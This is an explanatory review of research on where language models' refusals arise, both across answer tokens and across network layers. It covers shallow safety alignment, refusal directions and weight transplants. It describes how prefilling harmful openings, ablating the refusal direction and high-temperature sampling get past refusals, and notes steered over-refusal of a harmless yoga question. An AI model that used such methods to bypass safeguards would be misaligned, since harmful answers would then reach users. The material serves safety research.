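# At what depth language models decide to refuse, and whether alignment training reaches it

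## How a chat model answers and how it is trained to refuse

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models that their developers have trained further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse certain requests, such as a request for help with a violent crime. An input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse is called a jailbreak, and people have found many of them. Much of the research on why refusal fails is about how deep the training goes, that is, whether it changes the model thoroughly or only near the surface. The answer depends a good deal on what "deep" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of what happens between a request and an answer.

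### From a request to an answer

A tokenizer first cuts the request into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and uses these vectors to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In the notation of *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), this probability is $p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$, where $t_i$ is the next token and $t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}$ are the tokens before it.

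Each run of the model gives a probability distribution for only the next token. To write an answer, the software picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It can pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). Raising a setting called temperature flattens the distribution, so unlikely tokens turn up more often.

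Refusal is probabilistic, so the same model can refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) sampled new answers at a high temperature for prompts that seven open models had refused under greedy decoding. On average, 91.9% of the samples were still coherent refusals. But between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, received at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries.

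The other consequence is that an answer's opening becomes part of the input for everything after it. A model that has written "I cannot" will probably go on to refuse, while one that has written "Sure, here is" will probably go on to help. Anyone who controls the software can also write the opening themselves and have the model continue from it, which researchers call prefilling.

Refusals begin in very few ways. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, began 96.1% of its answers to a set of 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for dialogue research, reports that refusals from the later Llama-3 8B Instruct mostly start with the token "I". That model's answers to harmless requests start in many more ways. Their most likely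 first token, "Here", had an average probability of only 0.26. Many experiments therefore use the first token as a stand-in for refusal, although a model can also begin with "I" and then help.

### Layers and the residual stream

The long calculation happens in a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. At each token position a single running vector, the residual stream, passes up through the stack, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's work at position $i$ as two additions:

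$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The attention part (Attn) brings in information from the same position and earlier ones. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information already at each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

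Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, that the stream at any layer equals the starting vector plus the sum of whatever the layers so far have written. A researcher can therefore stop at layer 12, read the running total, add something to it or subtract something from it, and let the calculation continue. Researchers often read or add a direction, which is a line in the space of possible vectors along which some property varies, such as how harmful a request is. The idea that properties correspond to directions is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues judge it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

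### The tokens after the request

A model trained only to continue text has no fixed way to distinguish a user's words from its own. Developers solve this with a chat template, which uses special marker tokens to label each message as coming from the system (standing instructions, usually from the developer), the user or the assistant. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the prompt ends with a marker that closes the user's message, followed by a header that opens the assistant's turn. The model then writes the assistant's message.

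Arditi and colleagues call the template tokens after the request post-instruction tokens. They are the same for every request and have no content of their own, but attention can bring information about what the user asked into the stream at their positions. The model computes the first token of its answer from the last of these positions, so whatever makes an answer start with "I cannot" has to reach that position.

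This makes the end of the template a good place to look for a refusal before the model writes anything. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the residual stream at the last prompt token to estimate whether the greedy answer would be a refusal. When the classifier was confident enough, they let it overrule or replace a check of the answer's opening words. Their models included some from 2026, so the signal is not limited to older systems.

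### What safety training alters

A chat model starts as a base model, which is a network pretrained to predict the next token across a huge amount of web text. Lambert notes that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the web.

Developers then train the base model on example conversations with good answers. As in pretraining, they train the model to make the next token more probable, but they score only the tokens in the answers, so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict users' questions. Some of the examples pair harmful requests with refusals.

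After imitation comes preference or reward optimisation. In the classic version, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The chat model then writes its own answers and training pushes it towards those that score well, subject to a penalty:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

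Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen earlier copy of it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty keeps $\pi$ close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce odd text that gets a high reward but reads badly. Other methods train the model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model.

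Safety training is the part of all this that teaches refusal, and the model that comes out at the end is an aligned model. The safety part can be small. One open model, RealSafe-R1-7B, got its safety training from about 15,000 examples, roughly 10,000 of them plain harmful queries and 5,000 jailbreak prompts. It adds no new component and no list of banned topics. It adjusts existing weights, and the adjusted weights give different probabilities. (Commercial products often put separate filters around the model as well, and a filter can block a request that the model would have answered.)

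Neither kind of training explicitly specifies where in an answer the safety should lie. Qi and colleagues say that the process does not encode any notion of depth. Imitation adds up a score over all the answer's tokens, and the usual reward is one number for the whole answer.

### KL divergence

The penalty above uses KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. Researchers use the same quantity to find where in an answer training has changed the model. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

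$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical.

Take the first position of an answer to a harmful request, and lump all the possible tokens into two outcomes: a refusal opening or anything else. Suppose the base model gives a refusal opening a probability of 5% and the aligned model gives it 95%. With the aligned model as $P$,

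$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 2.80 - 0.15 = 2.65 \text{ nats.}$$

Now take some choice of word 200 tokens later, where the base model gives one option 58% and the aligned model gives it 60%:

$$0.60 \ln\frac{0.60}{0.58} + 0.40 \ln\frac{0.40}{0.42} \approx 0.0203 - 0.0195 \approx 0.001 \text{ nats.}$$

The change at the opening is about three thousand times larger than the later shift, which would add up to only about 0.4 nats even over 500 positions. A plot of divergence against position can therefore spike sharply at the start and look almost flat afterwards, even if the later differences are not exactly zero.

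The order of the distributions matters because the formula weights each outcome by its probability under $P$. Its value is large when $P$ gives high probability to an outcome that $Q$ makes rare, and smaller in the reverse case. The comparison model also matters. The training penalty usually measures distance from the model as it was after imitation, which may already refuse, while Qi and colleagues measure distance from the base model. They also run both models over a fixed harmful answer that the aligned model would seldom write by itself, so their measurement is about what the aligned model would do next if it had already written that much.

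### What each research tool can show

KL divergence compares outputs. Researchers have several other tools for studying what happens in the layers, and some support much stronger conclusions than others.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations (the vectors inside it) to predict some property, such as whether the request was harmful. If the probe does well, the information is readable at that layer, but the model may not use it. The activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. A complicated enough probe can also find patterns in noise, so careful researchers also test their probes on random labels. Barez and colleagues recommend treating probes as a source of hypotheses. A poor result isn't conclusive either, since the probe may be too simple for the way the model stores the property.

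The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the stream at a middle layer to get the token the model would predict if the calculation stopped there. Running it at every layer shows where "I" becomes the leading prediction after a harmful request. This is a more demanding test than a probe, because the information has to be in the form that the output step uses. But *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining these methods to non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) notes that a weak reading doesn't show that the information is missing. The lens also misses indirect effects, where one layer matters because of what it makes later layers do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says researchers have to intervene to detect those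 effects.

Steering is one way to intervene. Arditi and colleagues average the activations over harmful requests, average them over harmless ones, and subtract to get a vector $r$. They add $r$ to the stream during a harmless request and see whether the model now refuses. The opposite test is ablation, which removes the stream's component along $r$ during a harmful request:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} x$$

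where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. If refusals appear when researchers add the vector and stop when they remove it, the direction has a causal role, and researchers call it a refusal direction. It need not be the whole mechanism, as Barez and colleagues stress, because other structures may contribute and an intervention can disturb several things at once. When ablation changes nothing, the model may simply have a backup route. It is also worth checking where a study intervened. Arditi and colleagues add the vector at one layer but ablate it at all of them, so the ablation by itself cannot tell anyone which layer matters.

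In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) test the trained parameters directly with weight transplants. They copy selected weights from a safety-trained model into a counterpart that lacks the safety training, and count how many refusals transfer. Because the two models share an architecture, any new refusals must come from the copied weights. In their search for the most useful block of MLP layers, layers 8–11 ranked first every time, in both a 28-layer and a 32-layer model. The results show which weights can transfer refusal to another model, but not how those weights produce it. The main tests used only 30 harmful prompts each, all chosen because the safety-trained model refused them and its counterpart complied.

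### Three meanings of depth

Token depth is how many tokens into the answer a position lies. "Shallow safety alignment" means that safety training changes the model's probabilities mainly over the first few answer tokens. Layer depth is how far up the stack of layers a computation happens, and the claim about a block at layers 8–11 concerns this kind of depth. The third sense of depth is whether training has made the model worse at writing harmful text or only made it unlikely to start.

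Layer depth and token depth can differ. In a hypothetical 32-layer model, harm could become readable at layer 10 and "I" could become the most likely first token at layer 28, while the model's probabilities match the base model's from the sixth answer token onwards. The refusal would take most of the layers to compute but have almost no effect on the text after the opening. Training could also reach far in token depth through a narrow band of layers, for example by editing weights in only four layers to make a model worse at harmful text throughout the answer.

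*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the assistant header, the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, partway through harmful answers and probed the activations there. Across several model families, harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart the further the answer had gone. So a probe can detect harm in a model's activations deep into an answer, even while the model continues writing it. The probe results don't show whether the model uses this signal when it writes normally.

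Structure in a model's deep layers may not come from safety training. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained probes to recognise safety refusals and tested them on refusals for lack of knowledge, then did the reverse. The probes trained on safety refusals transferred better, mostly in the middle and late layers. The base models already had this asymmetry, and fine-tuning left it largely intact.

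The question about abilities is the hardest to settle from outside. In ordinary testing, a model that cannot write a harmful answer gives the same replies as one that can but always refuses. The difference shows only when someone gets past the refusal or compares the aligned model's weights and activations with those of its base model.

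## The view that safety training changes only the first few words of an answer

Researchers who compare aligned models with their base models tend to find them surprisingly alike. The differences cluster near the start of the answer, and refusals seem to depend mostly on their first few words. This idea began as a claim about chat training in general, and about a year later Qi and colleagues applied it to safety.

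### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which of its many learned formats to use in conversation. If that's right, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model. They trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning, and human raters found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases.

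The model did less well on safety. Only 13 of its 1,000 training examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to respond unsafely when that intent was implicit.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had an aligned model write answers and checked how highly the base model ranked each token the aligned model chose. For Llama-2-7B, across 1,000 prompts, the chosen token was also the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens on which the models differed most were largely stylistic, along with words of caution and refusal such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry". The models differed less as the answer went on.

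The hypothesis has not held up well as a theory of everything that post-training does. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that models mostly stop improving at style and format after about 100 examples but keep getting better at reasoning with more. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that nobody had properly defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", so supporters offered unrelated kinds of evidence and critics could choose which interpretation to attack.

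Refusal fits the hypothesis better than mathematics does. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) froze every layer of a base model and retrained only the unembedding matrix to imitate the aligned model's probabilities. This can change which tokens the model prefers but not how it processes the text. They compared the result with two methods that take fewer resources. One trains the model on the LIMA examples. The other, Urial, is a prompt from Lin and colleagues that includes a few sample answers and changes no weights.

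| Version of Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers | Maths accuracy | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66% | 3.7% | 34% |
| Base model trained on LIMA examples | 84% | 5.8% | 42% |
| Base model with the Urial prompt | 7% | 4.9% | 41% |
| Base model with retrained unembedding | 0% | 14.0% | 66% |
| Aligned model | 0% | 23.0% | 68% |

The retrained matrix recovered all of the safety gain but only about half of the gain in maths. On Mistral-7B the safety recovery was slightly less complete, with harmful answers falling from 92% to 12%, compared with 6% for the aligned model. The LIMA row shows that learning the format of a helpful answer made the model more likely to give harmful ones. So learning the chat format isn't enough to make a model refuse. Something else has to steer it towards refusal, though a prompt can apparently do most of that.

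Because the layers stayed frozen, the base model's activations must already have contained whatever the retrained model used to recognise harmful requests. There is some direct evidence that base models already have a limited tendency to refuse. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. Newer base models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT transcripts in their training data. But Pythia 12B, whose data predates ChatGPT, still refused 13% of harmful requests, according to a comment by the post's author.

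### What "shallow" means

Qi and colleagues first posted their paper in June 2024, and it won an Outstanding Paper Award at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They call safety alignment shallow if it mainly adapts the base model's probabilities "only over the very first few output tokens", enough to produce a basic refusal. A deeply aligned model would still be likely to stop, no matter how far into a harmful answer it was.

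This definition has no cut-off for "mainly" or "few". Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a formal version. For a harmful prompt $x$ and the first $t$ tokens of an answer $y_{:t}$, alignment is shallow if, for any small $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, there are positions $t_1 \le t_2$ such that

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{data}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{:t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{:t})\big) < \varepsilon_1 \quad \text{for } t < t_1,$$

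$$\big\| p_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{:t}) - p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{:t}) \big\| < \varepsilon_2 \quad \text{for } t > t_2.$$

Here $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the safety-training answers. Early in an answer, the aligned model matches this distribution, and after $t_2$ it is nearly identical to the base model. The formula sets no upper limit on $t_2$, so how short the "shallow" part is has to be measured.

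### Giving a base model the first words of a refusal

If refusal mostly depends on the opening, a base model with no safety training should become fairly safe when someone starts its answer with a refusal. Qi and colleagues tested this on the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B (a small open model from Google), using HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. They started each answer with a few words of refusal, let the model continue, and had GPT-4 score the answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

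| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no opening supplied, the aligned versions gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time. Supplying about five words therefore closed nearly the whole gap between models with and without safety training. The wording of the opening matters because a text that starts "I apologize" can still go on to help, whereas one that starts "I apologize, but I cannot" is much less likely to.

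Qi and colleagues think this happens because a base model has already learned from written language that a text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. In a related measurement, Lyu and colleagues ran the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B over 256 harmful instructions, each with a written refusal and a written harmful answer, and recorded the probability of each next token. For both kinds of answer, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off, so a base model will continue either kind once it has been started.

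Qi and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if it got the top score of 5, so a base model's answer counted as safe even if it drifted into nonsense or was partly harmful. Some of the improvement may therefore come from rambling rather than refusal. But the same rule applied with and without the openings, and it seems unlikely to account for a fall from 85.4% to 1.0%.

The experiment shows that changing only the opening words of an answer in training would score nearly as well on an ordinary safety test as changing the whole answer. To find out whether real safety training changes only those words, Qi and colleagues compared the trained models with their base versions.

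### Divergence along a harmful answer

They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions. They then ran the aligned model and its base model over the same text and computed the KL divergence at every position $k$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

For both Llama and Gemma, the KL divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Safety training had used most of what the paper calls its KL "budget" on those first tokens.

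This comparison is stronger evidence than the earlier one by Lin and colleagues because it uses harmful answers. Two models will agree on most words of a polite, ordinary answer whatever their training. But forty tokens into instructions for a crime, a deeply aligned model should give a high probability to stopping and a base model should not. Their predictions should therefore differ widely, but the measured predictions were close.

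A spike at the start can come from any training after pretraining, not only safety training, because the comparison with the base model picks up all of it. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) found the same early peak and later decline in a model trained on general preference data. The spike also appears on school maths problems. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned version of Gemma4-31B put nearly all its probability on one first token, while the base version spread it more widely. Forcing the tuned model to start with a different token barely changed how often it got the answer right. So training can change the first token drastically even when that token has little effect on the answer. The case for shallow safety therefore also needs the refusal-opening experiment, because that experiment connects the opening to the rest of the answer.

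Qi and colleagues also point out that KL divergence measures the size of a change, not whether the change is towards safety. A high divergence late in the answer could come from a new habit of using bullet points. A low one is better evidence, but it can also mislead. Suppose that at each token of a harmful answer the aligned model has a 1% chance of breaking off to refuse, and the base model a 0.01% chance. The divergence is then only about 0.04 nats per token, which would look flat on a plot with a tall spike at the start. Yet the aligned model would have an 87% chance of stopping within 200 tokens. The plot therefore needs a behavioural check. Qi and colleagues did one by prefilling harmful openings, and the aligned models went on to give harmful answers more than half the time, so any tendency to recover was weak.

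### A model that looks perfectly safe

To show how training could end up here, Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case. Take a harmful answer $h$ with first token $h_1$, and let $h_{>1}$ be the rest. Suppose training pushes the probability of $h_1$ to zero and leaves everything after it alone, so that the model would continue with certainty:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1) = 0 \times 1 = 0$$

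The model never writes this answer on its own, so asking the question and reading the reply will not reveal a problem, however many times someone does it. But anyone who can supply the one missing token gets the rest of the answer every time.

In a less extreme comparison, two models can have the same total probability of writing a harmful answer but behave very differently once its first tokens are supplied. Suppose the answer is 100 tokens long. A shallow model gives the first token a probability of 0.00003 and each later token a probability of 1. A deep model gives each token a probability of 0.9 and breaks off to refuse with probability 0.1. Since $0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003$, both models write the full answer about three times in 100,000 attempts. If the first ten tokens are supplied, the shallow model always finishes the answer, while the deep model does so with probability $0.9^{90}$,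 which is still less than one in 10,000.

Ordinary training does little to favor a model whose safety extends beyond the first few words. In imitation training, the model copies answers that people wrote, and people don't naturally write answers that start giving harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reward training, the model gets scores for its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that could be penalized for what comes next. Qi and colleagues offer this as an informal explanation, and Lyu and colleagues have since tried to prove a version of it.

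The claim is also narrower than people sometimes suggest. Qi and colleagues write that shallow alignment explains various vulnerabilities, "though not universally for all vulnerabilities", and mention other kinds of depth, such as whether safety survives further training. Prateek Mittal, one of the paper's senior researchers, said in an interview for *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* (O'Regan, 2025) that deeper alignment is necessary but not sufficient for stronger defences.

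### Measurements on newer models

Llama-2 dates from 2023 and the Gemma models from early 2024, and all are small by current standards. Qi and colleagues chose them because they thought these models' safety training was the closest among open models to what the leading companies were using. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement on most commercial models because it requires the base model's probabilities, which companies rarely release.

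The pattern persists in newer open models but looks less extreme. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) measured the divergence between the aligned and base versions of Llama-3.1-8B on HEx-PHI prompts. It started at about 1.8 and fell to about 0.5 within the first 20 tokens, which is a clear decline but still well above zero. If the divergence stayed at 0.5 for another 200 tokens, the later positions would add up to far more divergence than the opening, and it would no longer be true that most of the change from training was in the first few words.

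Some of the remaining difference between base and aligned models seems to have little to do with harm. Bach and colleagues also counted "base-favoured" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. The count fell from about 45 in the first positions to about 35 after position 15 with harmful prompts, and from about 30 to 25 with benign prompts. The most common of these tokens were line breaks, brackets, quotation marks and the end-of-text token. This count compared a Llama-3.1 base model with an aligned Llama-3 model, so part of the difference may come from the change of version rather than from alignment.

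*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) also concludes that current safety alignment is superficial, but from different evidence. It reports that performance on the safety task held up when the attention heads that matter most for reasoning were switched off, which suggests that refusal doesn't depend on reasoning through a request. This result doesn't directly show how many tokens of the answer training changes, and the tests relied on probes rather than the model's actual answers.

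By late 2026, *ShallowDefend* (2026) described the shallowness of safety alignment as already known. Its own model has to assess a conversation before deciding whether to answer, and the divergence between this aligned model and an unaligned counterpart spreads over the assessment, peaks around the token that states the decision, and then fades. *SAVeR²* (2026) made the same kind of measurement on a model trained to reason about safety, and found that the divergence stayed high throughout the answer on safety prompts but very low on general ones. Both results come from methods designed to move or extend the effect of safety training, so they are not evidence about ordinary chat models. They do show that a spike in divergence on the first few tokens depends on how a model is trained.

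## The view that refusal is produced in a narrow band of layers

A refusal shows in the first few words of an answer, which the model computes using all of its layers. Several groups of researchers think that a few layers near the middle are mainly responsible for refusal. If they are right, safety training acts on a small part of the network as well as a small part of the answer, and changing those layers could undo it. The evidence that middle layers matter is fairly good, but the evidence that refusal is confined to a narrow band is much weaker, partly because different methods locate it in different layers.

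### The first attempts to find refusal inside the network

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute a candidate vector at each post-instruction token in each layer. They tested the candidates on other requests and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, without changing much else. When they added the chosen vector, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

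This result doesn't show which layers produce refusal, although it made refusal look simple. The chosen vector comes from the layer where the direction is easiest to use, but an earlier layer may have written that direction into the residual stream. The removal test can't identify the layers either, because it covers every layer at once.

The direction isn't always the whole mechanism, since two Llama-2 models could apparently still refuse without it. With the direction removed and no system prompt, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Adding its default system prompt reduced this to 22.6%. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. In the Qwen models, the system prompt made little difference.

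*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025; first version 2024) explicitly claims that a small set of consecutive middle layers is crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. The researchers compared activations at each layer for pairs of normal requests and for pairs of one normal and one malicious request. The two kinds of pair look alike in the lowest layers, then begin to differ. To find where the crucial layers begin and end, the researchers scaled the weights of candidate layers and counted how often the model then refused harmless requests.

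Requests can separate inside a network for reasons that have nothing to do with refusal, such as their topic, so the comparison of activations is only suggestive. Harm is also readable well outside the middle layers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, trained probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the probes told harmful from harmless requests with high accuracy at a range of depths. (They also classed many harmless requests that merely sound dangerous as malicious, so they may have been detecting alarming language rather than harm.)

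Howard and colleagues trained a probe to sort harmful requests into ten categories. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.903 in the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.937 in layer 22, the layer they selected. Most of the information about the type of harm is therefore already available in the first layer. If a narrow band of layers does produce refusal, it probably turns this information into a refusal rather than detecting the harm.

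In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the weights that safety depends on from those that ordinary usefulness depends on. According to Zong and colleagues' summary, the safety-critical part was about 3% of the parameters, or 2.5% of the ranks (the simple components that add up to a weight matrix). This small share doesn't show that safety depends on a narrow band of layers, because 3% of a 32-layer model's parameters could all lie in one layer or be scattered through all 32.

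### Copying weights from a safety-trained model

In August 2026, Zong and colleagues tested depth more directly with their weight transplants, using two pairs of models. The Qwen models have 28 layers each and are RealSafe-R1-7B and its counterpart without the safety training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The Llama models have 32 layers each and are the safety-tuned saferlhf_ultra_sft and Llama-3.1-8B.

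They read the answers by hand and counted explicit refusals on 30 harmful prompts from each of three benchmarks. Because of how they chose the prompts, an unmodified counterpart should refuse about 0 of the 30, and a complete copy of the safety-trained model should refuse about 30.

| Weights copied | Qwen pair, TwinPrompt | Qwen pair, SGXSTest | Qwen pair, AdvBench | Llama pair, TwinPrompt | Llama pair, SGXSTest | Llama pair, AdvBench |
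|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| Everything in the lower half | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Everything in the upper half | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| MLP weights in layers 8–11 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In every comparison, the MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights. Size may explain part of this difference, since the MLP matrices hold about four times as many parameters as the attention matrices in Llama-3.1-8B and about seven times as many in the Qwen models. The MLP weights also caused refusals of harmless prompts. In the Qwen pair, the counterpart refused 11 of 30 such prompts after receiving the MLP weights and none after receiving the attention weights.

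To test how refusal depends on depth, the researchers divided the MLP weights into four-layer blocks and added them one at a time, each time choosing the block that increased refusals most. They chose layers 8–11 first in all six searches, which is the study's main evidence that refusal is concentrated in the middle of the network.

The margins were tiny, though. In four of the searches, layers 8–11 beat the next best block by a single refusal. In the other two, both on SGXSTest, they tied with other blocks and won on a tie-break that counted safe answers other than refusals. For the Llama pair, all eight blocks tied at zero. The models answered at a temperature of 0.6, so a rerun could easily change a count by one or two. It would still be a surprising coincidence for the same block to come first six times, but the six results aren't independent, because three searches used one pair of models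 and three used the other.

In a larger test on the Qwen pair, with 100 harmful prompts selected in the same way, layers 8–11 had a slightly clearer lead. They transferred 13 refusals, compared with 11 for layers 20–23 and 8 for layers 4–7.

If a narrow band of layers produced refusal, copying that band should transfer most refusals and copying the rest of the network should transfer few. Neither happened in the larger test. Copying layers 8–11 transferred only 13 refusals, compared with 61 for all the MLP weights. Copying everything in the upper half of the network, which excludes layers 8–11, transferred 44 refusals, while copying everything in the lower half, which includes them, transferred only 24. Copying five consecutive layers transferred 8 refusals whether they came from the bottom, the middle or the top.

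In the Llama pair, by contrast, layers 8–11 alone transferred almost nothing. The lower half still transferred many more refusals than the upper half on two of the three benchmarks, so the important weights do seem to lie fairly low. Zong and colleagues suggest that the amount and variety of safety training may explain why single blocks did so little in this pair. The choice of models could also matter. They say the safety-trained model started from the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, but list its counterpart only as Llama-3.1-8B. If that means the pretrained model, the copied weights reflect ordinary chat training as well as safety training.

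Adding more safety-trained weights sometimes reduced refusals. On TwinPrompt, refusals in the Qwen pair rose from 7 with one block to 24 with six, then fell to 19 with all seven. Five of the six searches had at least one such drop. Refusals also fell within the favoured block, where layer 8 alone produced 6 on AdvBench and layers 8 and 9 together produced 2. A block's score on its own therefore doesn't measure its share of the refusal. The drops probably occur because training adjusted all the layers together, so a safety-trained layer can work poorly when its neighbours come from a different model.

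### Where the refusal words appear

With the logit lens, which reads off the token that each layer would predict, the words of a refusal show up only in much later layers. Howard and colleagues applied it to 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers like the Qwen pair. All 17 began "I'm sorry, but I". At layer 18, "sorry" wasn't the leading prediction in any of them. At layer 22 it led in 14, and by layer 23 it led in all 17. The word that then states the refusal, such as "cannot", led in 10 of the 17 at layer 22.

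These readings come from the point where the model has written "I'm" and "sorry" is the next token. They show where a word forms in a refusal that has already begun, and Howard and colleagues caution that they don't identify a causal decision point. Their classifier at the last prompt token, which predicts a refusal before the answer begins, scored at least 0.992 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale for all seven models in the study.

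The layers that cause a refusal can be well below those where its words appear. Suppose that layers 8–11 write a vector that makes the model decline. The logit lens compares the residual stream with the vectors for individual tokens, so it won't reveal this vector unless it resembles the one for a token such as "I" or "sorry". Higher layers can read the vector and convert it into an opening that fits the language and style of the conversation. A lower layer may also write the vector at an earlier token, perhaps in the request itself, in which case a later attention layer must carry it to the position where the answer starts.

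Weight transplants and the logit lens also measure different things. A transplant can only detect layers whose weights training changed. A base model can already write apologies, and if safety training leaves the layers that do this mostly unchanged, copying them will transfer little, even though every refusal passes through them. Both results could then be correct, with layers 8–11 being where training taught the model to refuse and layers 22–23 being where the model selects the wording. But nobody has shown this in a single model, because the transplant and logit-lens results come from different models.

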